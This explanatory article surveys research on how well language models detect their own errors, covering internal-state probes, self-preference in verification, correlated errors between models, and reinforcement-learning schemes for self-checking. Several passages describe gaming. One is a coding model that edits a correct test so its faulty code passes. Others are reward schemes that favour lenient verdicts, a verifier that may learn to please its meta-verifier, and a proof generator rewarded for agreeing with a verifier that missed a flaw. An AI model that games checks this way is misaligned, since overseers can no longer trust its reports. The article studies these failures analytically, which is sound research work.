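| Wrong answer | Accepted by Gemma |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible | 31% |
| Clearly wrong | 11% |
| Unrelated | 2% |

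Gemma still accepted at least 97% of right answers, so its tendency to accept answers weakened only when the answer looked wrong. The difference in questions could explain why Gemma accepted more of its own errors, without any favouritism. Its own errors came from questions it had failed, whereas GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to every question, including the many that Gemma had answered correctly. Someone who knows the capital of Australia will reject "Sydney" whoever suggests it. When Gemma replaced GPT-4o's wrong answers, it was right 83% to 89% of the time, which also suggests that it could already answer many of those questions.

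### Detectors that read the internal state

If a model's internal state contains signs of error that don't appear in its text, a separate detector might be able to find them. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a small network with about 5 million parameters that leaves the model unchanged. Gnosis uses the states of the model's last layer across the whole answer, along with records of how much each token drew on earlier ones, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. To train it, the researchers had each model answer about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions, then labelled each response right or wrong by checking it against the known answer.

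Researchers tested Gnosis on four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.97 on competition maths, 0.83 to 0.89 on trivia, and 0.74 to 0.83 on academic questions, which it was not trained on. It was nearly as accurate after seeing only the first 40% of an answer, so a system could use it to abandon a failing attempt early.

Gnosis had mixed results against much larger judges, although Ghasemabadi and Niu say it consistently outperforms them. On maths answers by Qwen3 4B Instruct, Gnosis scored 0.93 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.84. On maths answers by gpt-oss-20B, Gnosis scored 0.85 and Gemini scored 0.92. Some of Gnosis's success may come from recognizing hard questions, since the maths test mixed contests of different difficulty.

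In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what goes wrong inside a model. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), replaces part of each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a trained substitute that produces nearly the same output using a few active features. People can interpret some of these features, such as one associated with multiplication. For each reasoning step, CRV builds a graph of how the features influenced each other and the output. A classifier then predicts whether the step is wrong from properties of the graph, such as its density and the number of active features.

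| Task | CRV (AUROC) | Best other method (AUROC) | Right steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| True/false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

On the word problems, if CRV were set strictly enough to catch 19 in 20 wrong steps, it would also reject four in five correct ones. The signs of error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on word problems, below the best simpler method. Training on all three tasks together largely solved this problem, so the classifier seems to need examples of each kind of error. Zhao and colleagues consider CRV too slow for everyday use and present it as a research tool.

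Both methods need access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can try them only on models whose makers release those internals. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here tested the strongest commercial models of 2026 on their own errors. Those models make fewer errors on such questions, but we cannot infer from results on smaller models whether they are also better at noticing the errors they still make.

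### Can the model use what a probe finds?

A probe's success shows that a pattern in the model's internal state correlates with errors, or with the verdict "yes", but not that the model uses the pattern. People train an error detector with labels that mark which answers were wrong, and the model had no such labels when it answered.

The information may not be specific to the model that made the error. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on the smallest Qwen3 model and used it to judge answers by the larger ones. It scored 0.93 on the 4B Thinking model's maths answers, compared with 0.96 for a detector trained on that model. The larger models' states have different dimensions, so the small model presumably had to process their answers while Gnosis read the small model's state. If so, much of the signal would be available to any similar model that processes the text.

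Changing the internal state gives better evidence of what the model uses. Zhao and colleagues did this when Llama miscalculated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers found a highly active multiplication feature. When they set it to zero, the model first added 7 to get 21 and then reached the right answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature. These cases suggest that CRV can help people find the cause of a mistake, but a feature that makes a model multiply too early is not evidence that the model detected the mistake.

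Kumaran and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses such a signal. They replaced the numbers representing Gemma's answer with averages from other questions, which left the model almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original state at the line break alone, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. A probe could also predict the verdict from the state one token later, but restoring that state did nothing, so a probe can find information that the model does not use.

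Disrupting the line-break state alone had no effect either. In some middle layers, disrupting both that state and the state at the answer's last token did more damage than disrupting the last-token state alone, so the two positions probably carry overlapping information. Gemma can evidently use the signal at the line break to reach its verdict, but it still approved 68% of its wrong answers in the main experiment, where that signal was intact.

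## Do models miss their own errors more often than those of others?

When Gemma judged wrong trivia answers, it accepted more of its own than of GPT-4o's. The choice of questions could contribute to this gap, because Gemma's own wrong answers all came from questions it had failed. A model can also appear to favor its own answers because it is lenient with every model's answers, or because its errors are hard for any verifier to spot.

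### Why a plain comparison misleads

Suppose two models, A and B, judge their own wrong answers and each other's, and accept the following shares of them.

| | A's wrong answers | B's wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted by A | 80% | 50% |
| Accepted by B | 50% | 20% |

Two differences between the models are enough to explain all four acceptance rates: A is more lenient than B, and A's errors are harder to detect. A need not favour itself, and B need not be hard on itself. A accepts 80% of its own errors and 50% of B's, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. B accepts 50% of A's errors and 20% of its own, which are odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. A's odds of accepting an error are therefore four times B's, whichever model made it, and both judges accept A's errors at four times the odds of B's.

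Now suppose B accepts 50% of its own errors instead of 20%. B then accepts both models' errors at the same rate, while A's odds of accepting an error are still four times as high for its own as for B's. Leniency and difficulty can no longer explain these results, so at least one model must favour its own errors. A could favour its own, or A's errors could be harder to spot and B could favour its own just enough to hide the difference. A study with more models can estimate each one's preference separately.

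### Six models judge one another

*Verification Mirage* does this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged all 20,394 wrong answers from the six, in a new context and without being told which model had written them. A statistical model then estimated the odds of acceptance from the verifier, the generator and the dataset, with an extra factor for models judging their own answers. The table shows that factor. The last column converts it into the percentage of its own errors that a verifier would accept if it accepted half of the comparable errors by other models.

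| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 8.53 | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
| Lingshu 7B | 2.32 | 70% |

All six ratios are well above 1, so leniency and hard-to-spot errors can't explain the result. The problem with Gemma's trivia test may still explain part of it, because a model probably knew the answers to many of the questions that other models got wrong. The analysis accounts for some questions being harder for a particular verifier, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

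A general bias toward its own answers could also make a model accept its own errors. To test this, the researchers had all six models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. But they also accepted their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. More than half of the 17.6-point gap therefore reflects a general bias toward their own answers.

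When a verifier judges its own work, its false acceptance rate rises by 17.6 points and its false rejection rate falls by 10.5. The 7.1-point difference means that it separates right answers from wrong ones less well. This is an average, and models varied widely. The difference was 26 points for Gemma 4 and slightly negative for MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main analysis. With only 100 wrong answers per model, the estimates for single models are imprecise, and none of the six showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

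The study does not establish why models accept their own errors, but a large part of the reason is probably that the verifier makes the same errors as the generator. For each of 1,503 wrong answers, the same model answered the question again without seeing its first answer. Only 8% of the new answers were right, and about three-quarters repeated the original error or were compatible with it. A model that verifies its own answers by solving the problem again will therefore usually agree with its first answer, even when that answer is hidden.

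A narrower check, called MirageCheck, worked better. Suppose the model first answers that there is fluid in the left lung, then on a second attempt says the right lung. The model turns this disagreement into a neutral question, such as which side the fluid is on, and answers it from the image in a new context that contains neither earlier answer. It then decides which of the two answers the new observation supports. Averaged over the five datasets, false acceptance fell from 73% to 40%. The reported averages also imply that false rejection rose from about 16% to 38%, so much of the fall came from rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. Even so, the sum of the two error rates fell from 89% to 78%, so the verifier did become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

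### Does the pattern hold outside medicine?

Medical images may be an unusually hard case. *Verification Mirage* also measured how often five models accepted their own wrong answers, and the rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for everyday ones. The study did not compare models' own errors with those of others on everyday images, so the odds ratios may not apply to such images. They may also not apply to larger models.

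The evidence from mathematical proofs is more mixed. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for 80 recent olympiad problems. Human experts checked 1,860 steps in 200 of these proofs and marked 780 of the steps wrong, including any that relied on an earlier mistake. The three models then judged every step, including their own.

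Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two models. This is consistent with a blind spot for its own errors, and Pandit and colleagues link it to earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors and better on its own, and all three models, including Claude, found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. As with models A and B, differences between the generators could explain most of this, with Gemini's errors being harder to spot than Claude's. Gemini may still have had some extra trouble with its own errors, but the study did not separate the two effects.

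Verifiers also differed in leniency. The averages that Pandit and colleagues report imply that GPT-5 and Gemini each caught about 79% of the wrong steps, while Claude caught about 44% and accepted nearly all the right ones. GPT-5 judged Claude's proofs better than Claude did. For someone choosing among these three verifiers, general ability would therefore matter more than whether the verifier had written the proof.

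Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. They compared what happened when a model's answers were checked by the model itself, by another model in its family and by models from other families. Self-verification usually improved accuracy least, and checking across families improved it most. More accurate models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

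Part of this advantage may come from the choice of generators. When a strong model checks other families, many of the models it judges are weaker, so they leave more room for improvement and probably make more obvious errors. For example, a verifier that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones has a gain of 20 points if the generator is right half the time, but less than 3 points if the generator is right 95% of the time.

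Some models also check their answers before anyone asks them to. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model checks its work as it goes, the errors left in its final answer are ones its own checks have already missed. A second check by the same model would then find little, even if it treated its own answers the same as anyone else's.

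Lu and colleagues provide better evidence that resemblance matters, from a comparison that excludes self-verification. Across 12 models, the more similar two models' written solutions were, the more of each other's wrong answers they tended to accept. This held both within and across model families. The result is only a correlation, but it suggests that models have trouble detecting errors similar to those they make, and that their own errors are the extreme case.

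### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) shows a model the same error while changing only its apparent source, which none of the studies above did. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model must continue a reply that already begins "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. The test records whether the model ends up with the right answer.

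The test covered fourteen open models that had not been trained for long reasoning. The table shows how often they reached the right answer on trivial questions, school maths problems and harder maths problems.

| Test | Error in the model's reply | Error in the user's message | Error in the reply, followed by "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| School maths | 18% | 88% | 80% |
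| Harder maths | 20% | 62% | 50% |

Tsui measures the gap as the percentage drop in a model's success rate when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If a model succeeds 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 20% when it is in its own reply, the gap is 75%. The average gap across the 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

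Reasoning models had little or no gap, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which contain many more corrections than those of ordinary models, where corrections are very rare.

But the inserted errors were not the model's own work, and Tsui claims only an effect of conversational role, not of authorship. The two versions also differ in what the model would normally do next. It has to respond to a wrong answer in a user's message, but it can stop after one in its own reply, as it did in the example with 1 + 1. Stopping does not mean that it would have judged the answer correct if asked. "Wait" may work so well because a reply can hardly end there.

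An experiment on the models' internal states suggests that the role also matters. Tsui measured how these states differed between the two versions, then shifted them towards the version with the user's error while leaving the text unchanged. On school maths, this raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 2% to 31%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. A random shift of the same size raised it only to 3%. Adding "Wait" barely moved the internal state in this direction, so "Wait" must work mostly in some other way.

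The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had left uncorrected in their own answers and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, and some of these successes may just reflect a second try. A model that makes an error unaided often lacks the knowledge to recognize it, even when the error is attributed to someone else.

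The two kinds of self-favouring therefore call for different remedies. Pasting an answer into a new conversation might help a model that fails to correct itself because of its role. But the models in *Verification Mirage* already judged their answers in a new context, without being told who wrote them, and still accepted their own errors more often than those of others.

### Does a second system solve the problem?

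A different model is less likely to share the generator's errors, but its errors are not necessarily independent of the generator's. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write separate programs for the same task, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority output. This assumes that independently written programs fail independently.

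*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs that people had written from one specification. According to Ganssle, each program went through a million automated tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes the individual programs as extremely reliable. But the programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

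Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate. Suppose one input in 100 is difficult, and each program fails on 1% of the difficult inputs and none of the others. Each program then fails on one input in 10,000. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in 100 million. But because they fail only on difficult inputs, they both fail on one input in a million, 100 times as often.

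The experiment does not show that extra versions are useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment tested only whether failures were statistically independent. In the example above, two programs still fail together far less often than one fails alone, but it is hard to know how large this benefit is. NASA's Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, because joint failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to count them.

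N-version programming used to be limited mostly to safety-critical systems because it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models now make extra versions cheap, and that people have begun experimenting with producing many of them. But if one model writes all the versions, they may have more in common than versions written by 27 programmers.

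Using several models would help more if their errors were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two random guesses among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Two Llama models, one built on the other, matched 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly known connection, yet they matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Agreement that close seems unlikely to be a coincidence. The models may have an undisclosed common origin, or the test may have recorded their failures in the same way.

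More worryingly, the study found that accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. Replacing two models with better ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that comparing their answers would miss. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the same concern in its title.

When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak voters could explain part of the shortfall, but with independent errors, a majority of 15 models would be right about 95% of the time even if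 each model were right only 70% of the time.

On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but someone who doesn't know the answers can't tell which model that is. With 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question, one model may also be right by luck.

A user could instead compare two models and distrust any answer on which they differ. Suppose the second model fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong option 87% of the time when it does. The comparison then misses about 44% of the first model's errors (0.5 × 0.87) and catches the other 56%, which could make a second model well worth running. But agreement between the two is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it would be if they erred independently.

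### When one model writes the code and the tests

People often ask a language model to write a program and then some tests for it. The model decides what each test should expect, so the tests are not a fully external check, even though a computer runs them and determines whether they pass.

Suppose a model is writing a program to identify leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The model overlooks the exception and writes code that checks only for divisibility by 4. It then writes tests to check that the program counts 2024 as a leap year and 2023 as a common year, and both pass. If it adds a test for 1900, that test will wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year, so it will pass too. The code and the tests share an error, as the faulty core's encryption and decryption did.

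The tests can still catch slips. If the model meant to write 4 but wrote 40, the program would reject 2024 and the test would fail. Running the tests therefore checks whether the code does what the model intended, but not whether the model intended the right thing. If the model instead runs the code and copies its outputs into the tests as the expected results, the tests will pass even if the code contains slips, and they can only detect later changes in what the code does.

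A failed test shows that the code or the test is wrong, but not which. Suppose a user adds a correct test, which checks that 1900 is not a leap year, and asks the model to make all the tests pass. If the model still treats 1900 as a leap year, it may change the test instead of the code.

The remedy is to get the expected results from another source. A user could take them from a published calendar or compare the program with an established date library. The user could also have the program count the leap years in a 400-year span, where the correct answer is 97 and the faulty version would give 100. A second model could write the tests from the specification without seeing the code. That would help if only the first model had forgotten the exception. If the specification itself said that every fourth year is a leap year, both models might follow it, and the faulty program would pass again.

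## Can training make self-verification reliable?

A model may miss its own errors because nothing in its training rewarded it for finding them. Since 2024, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to reward models for judging or revising their own answers. The trained models do better, but much of the improvement comes from rejecting fewer correct answers. Some of these models still accept most of their wrong answers.

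### Why rewarding right answers is not enough

Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (RLVR) usually rewards a model only when its final answer matches a stored correct answer. The model gets no reward for recognizing that an answer is wrong unless it then finds the right one, and no penalty for judging a wrong answer to be right.

Such training could still teach checking indirectly, since a model that notices a mistake can fix it before answering. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model to solve maths problems and another to judge its own solutions. The models then judged a different model's solutions, and the table shows how many of their verdicts were correct.

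| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's verdicts and made the middle-sized model's worse. The largest model's verdicts improved almost as much as those of the copy trained to judge, so training a model to solve problems can
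 also improve its verdicts, but not reliably.

The obvious remedy is to reward correct verdicts as well as correct answers. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the model writes a solution and a verdict on it in one response. A right answer earns 1 if the model judges it right and 0.5 if it judges it wrong. A wrong answer earns 0.25 if the model judges it wrong and nothing if it judges it right.

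Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. Calling it right earns an average reward of 0.4, while calling it wrong earns 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35. The model therefore gets more reward on average by calling the answer right, even though the answer is probably wrong. The same is true whenever the chance of being right is above one in three. A trained model may not find this strategy, but the reward favours a lenient verifier.

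### Rewarding a better second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, an early successful method from Google DeepMind that rewards a model's revisions rather than its verdicts on its answers. The model attempts each problem twice. Between attempts, it gets a message saying that its solution might contain an error and asking it to correct any it finds. The message is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

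The researchers first had a model imitate examples of successful corrections. These examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed which mistakes the model made, and it was worse at correcting the new ones. It also learned to change its answers very little. In one version, its first and second answers were both right on 55% of problems, and none changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

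Plain reinforcement learning on both attempts had a similar result, because a model can earn the full reward by making its first answer as good as possible and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. The second trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward:

bonus = *α* × (*y*₂ − *y*₁)

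Here *y*₁ and *y*₂ are 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong, and *α* is a positive number, ideally above 1. If *α* is 2, fixing a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2 and spoiling a right one incurs a penalty of 2. This creates an incentive to fail at first, since a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total and two right answers earn only 2. The model showed no sign of learning to do this. Its first attempts improved by the same amount as when the researchers left out the bonus.

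| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems | Before | After SCoRe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First attempt right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second attempt right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Went from wrong to right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Went from right to wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, the second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The model also had fewer wrong answers to fix after training, and the share it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%. On HumanEval, a programming test, however, another Gemini model improved mainly by fixing more errors.

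Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on single attempts only. Its second attempts still scored 2.4 points lower than its first, compared with a drop of 11.2 points for the original model.

### Rewarding a correct verdict

A model can revise its answers well without indicating which ones the user should trust. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to solve maths problems and to answer yes or no to whether a solution was right. Each model practised judging only on its recent solutions, so it learned from the kinds of error it was currently making.

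A reward of one point per correct verdict worked badly, because as a model improves, most of its solutions are right and it can earn nearly the full reward by accepting everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a larger reward for the rarer kind of correct verdict. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, accepting a right solution earns 2 × 2/8 = 0.5, and rejecting a wrong one earns 2 × 6/8 = 1.5. Accepting all eight solutions or rejecting all eight earns an average of 0.375 per verdict, while judging all eight correctly earns an average of 0.75.

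On solutions to 500 problems from the MATH set, training raised the accuracy of the larger model's verdicts from 73.2% to 87.2%. But 418 of the 500 solutions were correct, so a verifier that accepted every solution would have been 83.6% accurate. Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Accuracy and F1 together imply the following counts.

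| Verifier | Right solutions accepted (of 418) | Wrong solutions accepted (of 82) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | 414 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 402 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 411 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 418 | 49 |

The trained model almost never rejected a right solution, but it accepted 73% of its own wrong ones. Discarding the solutions it rejected would raise accuracy only from 83.6% to 87.3%. The much larger commercial models of the time also accepted most of these errors, so many of them were probably hard to spot. No combination of acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions fits the untrained model's two scores, perhaps because it sometimes gave no clear verdict. On the harder AIME contest problems, training raised the accuracy of the smaller model's verdicts from 38% to 56.7%, but a verifier that rejected every solution would have done about as well.

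Learning to judge did little harm to problem solving and often helped. The larger model solved 83.6% of the MATH problems, compared with 81.4% for a copy trained only to solve. The smaller one solved 43% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 37.7%.

Chen and colleagues went further and trained one copy of each model only to judge whether its own solutions were right, with no reward for solving problems. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. On average over six maths tests, these copies solved about as many problems as copies trained to solve them, and they wrote much less.

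| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% right, 1,604 tokens | 21.7% right, 1,227 tokens |
| 3 billion | 28.5% right, 3,273 tokens | 29.5% right, 1,936 tokens |
| 7 billion | 38.9% right, 4,458 tokens | 38.4% right, 1,152 tokens |

Alternating between the two kinds of training worked better still for the smallest and largest models, raising the largest to 40.3%.

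One likely reason is that judging a solution without an answer key often means solving the problem. *S²R* (2025) reports that existing models asked to verify an answer tend to solve the problem again and compare the results. Training a model to judge solutions would then also give it practice at solving problems. But solving a problem again often repeats the original error, so *S²R* also tries prompts that tell the model to verify an answer without solving the problem again.

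Chen and colleagues think their models wrote less because they had learned to recognize when a solution was probably wrong and needed checking. To test this, they took Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps with mistakes in them, and had each model continue from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the original model, while the one trained to solve did so only slightly more often. Because GPT-4.1 wrote the mistakes, the test may overstate how well the model trained to judge notices its own. Tsui found that models that could correct planted errors seldom corrected errors they had made themselves.

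### Accepting or retrying each step

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied the same questions in models small enough to train many times. The models had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters and used no ordinary language. They solved Sudoku puzzles or multiplied whole numbers in steps. For example, to multiply 34 by 27, a model could go from 34 × 27 + 0 to 34 × 20 + 238 and then to 34 × 0 + 918. The model marked each step as right or wrong, and if it marked a step wrong, it went back and tried again.

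Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this process, in which each attempted step is right with probability *m*, one wrong step ruins the answer, and the model can retry without limit. The earlier formula for the accuracy of accepted answers applies to each accepted step, with *m* in place of *p* and with *a* and *r* measured for steps instead of answers. The check therefore helps under the same condition, *a* + *r* < 1.

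Even a weak verifier can make a large difference over many steps. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, it gets all ten steps right about 35% of the time without checks. If it retries rejected steps, a verifier that accepts half of the wrong steps and rejects a tenth of the right ones raises this to 55%. A stricter verifier, which accepts a tenth of the wrong steps and rejects half of the right ones, raises it to 80%. But the model needs about 22 attempts to get through the ten steps with the stricter verifier, compared with about 12 with the lenient one.

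The theorem assumes that each retry has the same chance of success. Real retries may succeed less often, because models often repeat their errors, as they did in *Verification Mirage*. Yu and colleagues show that if a rejection makes later attempts less likely to succeed, the verifier must reject fewer correct steps for the checks to help.

In the experiments, the models first learned to mark steps as right or wrong from a rule-based checker's labels. This training improved their multiplication even with the checks switched off, much as in Chen's study. Turning the checks on usually raised accuracy further, unless the model rejected too many correct steps.

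Some models could also go back several steps when they kept rejecting their attempts. This helped with Sudoku but not with multiplication. A mistake on a Sudoku board often breaks a visible rule, but the only way to check a running total is to redo the earlier steps.

Finally, the researchers applied reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The models solved more problems of the sizes they had trained on, but barely improved on multiplications with longer numbers. They also rejected fewer correct steps and accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues describe this as trading one kind of error for another, not an improvement in checking. They suggest that false rejections use up limited attempts, so training favors leniency, and that changing only a few parameters can make a model more lenient. It is uncertain whether the same happens in large language models, but the same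 incentive exists whenever attempts are limited.

### Training a model to grade proofs

All these methods need a stored answer or a rule to tell which verdicts are correct. Neither is usually available for a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose. A right final answer can also come from bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained to grade proofs as well as write them.

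The researchers first collected 17,503 contest problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematical experts graded a sample of these, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and grade it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.

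The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade but citing faults the proof didn't have. To prevent this, experts also graded some of the verifier's reports, and the researchers used these grades to train a second verifier, the meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the grade. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the first verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades were no less accurate. But because the meta-verifier was used both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, the verifier may partly have learned how to get high scores from it rather than how to write better reports.

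The third step was to train a generator. When a generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded the assessment as well:

reward = *F* × (0.76*P* + 0.24*S* × *M*)

*F* is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. *P* is the verifier's grade for the proof. *S* is 1 minus the difference between *P* and the grade the generator gave its own proof. *M* is the meta-verification score for the generator's written assessment. If *F* and *M* are both 1, the rewards are as follows.

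| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets some reward for admitting that a proof has failed but far more for a good proof, so its best strategy is to find and repair faults before it finishes. This reward lacks the leniency of the FABSVer scheme. If a proof will score either 0 or 1, the generator should claim whichever score is more likely.

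As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Expert grading was slow, so the researchers automated it. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If enough analyses gave the lowest grade and passed this check, the proof received that grade. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof received a grade of 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

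| What needed a grade | Who or what graded it |
| --- | --- |
| First set of proofs, to train the verifier | Experts |
| First set of fault reports, to train the meta-verifier | Experts |
| The generator's proofs and self-assessments during training | Verifier and meta-verifier |
| New proofs in the last two rounds | Verifier and meta-verifier |
| Tests on 91 in-house problems and on repeated refinement | Final verifier |
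| Contest proofs | Experts |

For the contests, the final model both wrote and checked the proofs. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

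### Agreement without accuracy

The contest results show that the model can write excellent proofs, but they are weaker evidence about the reliability of its verdicts. Shao and colleagues report that every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and that the model typically identified the real faults in its other proofs. This is encouraging, but only four of the 24 contest problems lacked a complete proof, which is too few to estimate a false acceptance rate.

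Repeating a check 64 times helps catch errors that the model sometimes notices. If each analysis had a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the model does not recognize the flaw as a flaw, all 64 analyses can miss it.

Training can make such shared errors more common because both *P* and *S* depend on the verifier's grade, so the generator is rewarded for satisfying the verifier and agreeing with it. Suppose the verifier misses a gap in a proof and grades the proof 1. A generator that also calls the proof complete can earn a reward of 1, while one that honestly reports the gap and gives itself 0 can earn at most 0.76.

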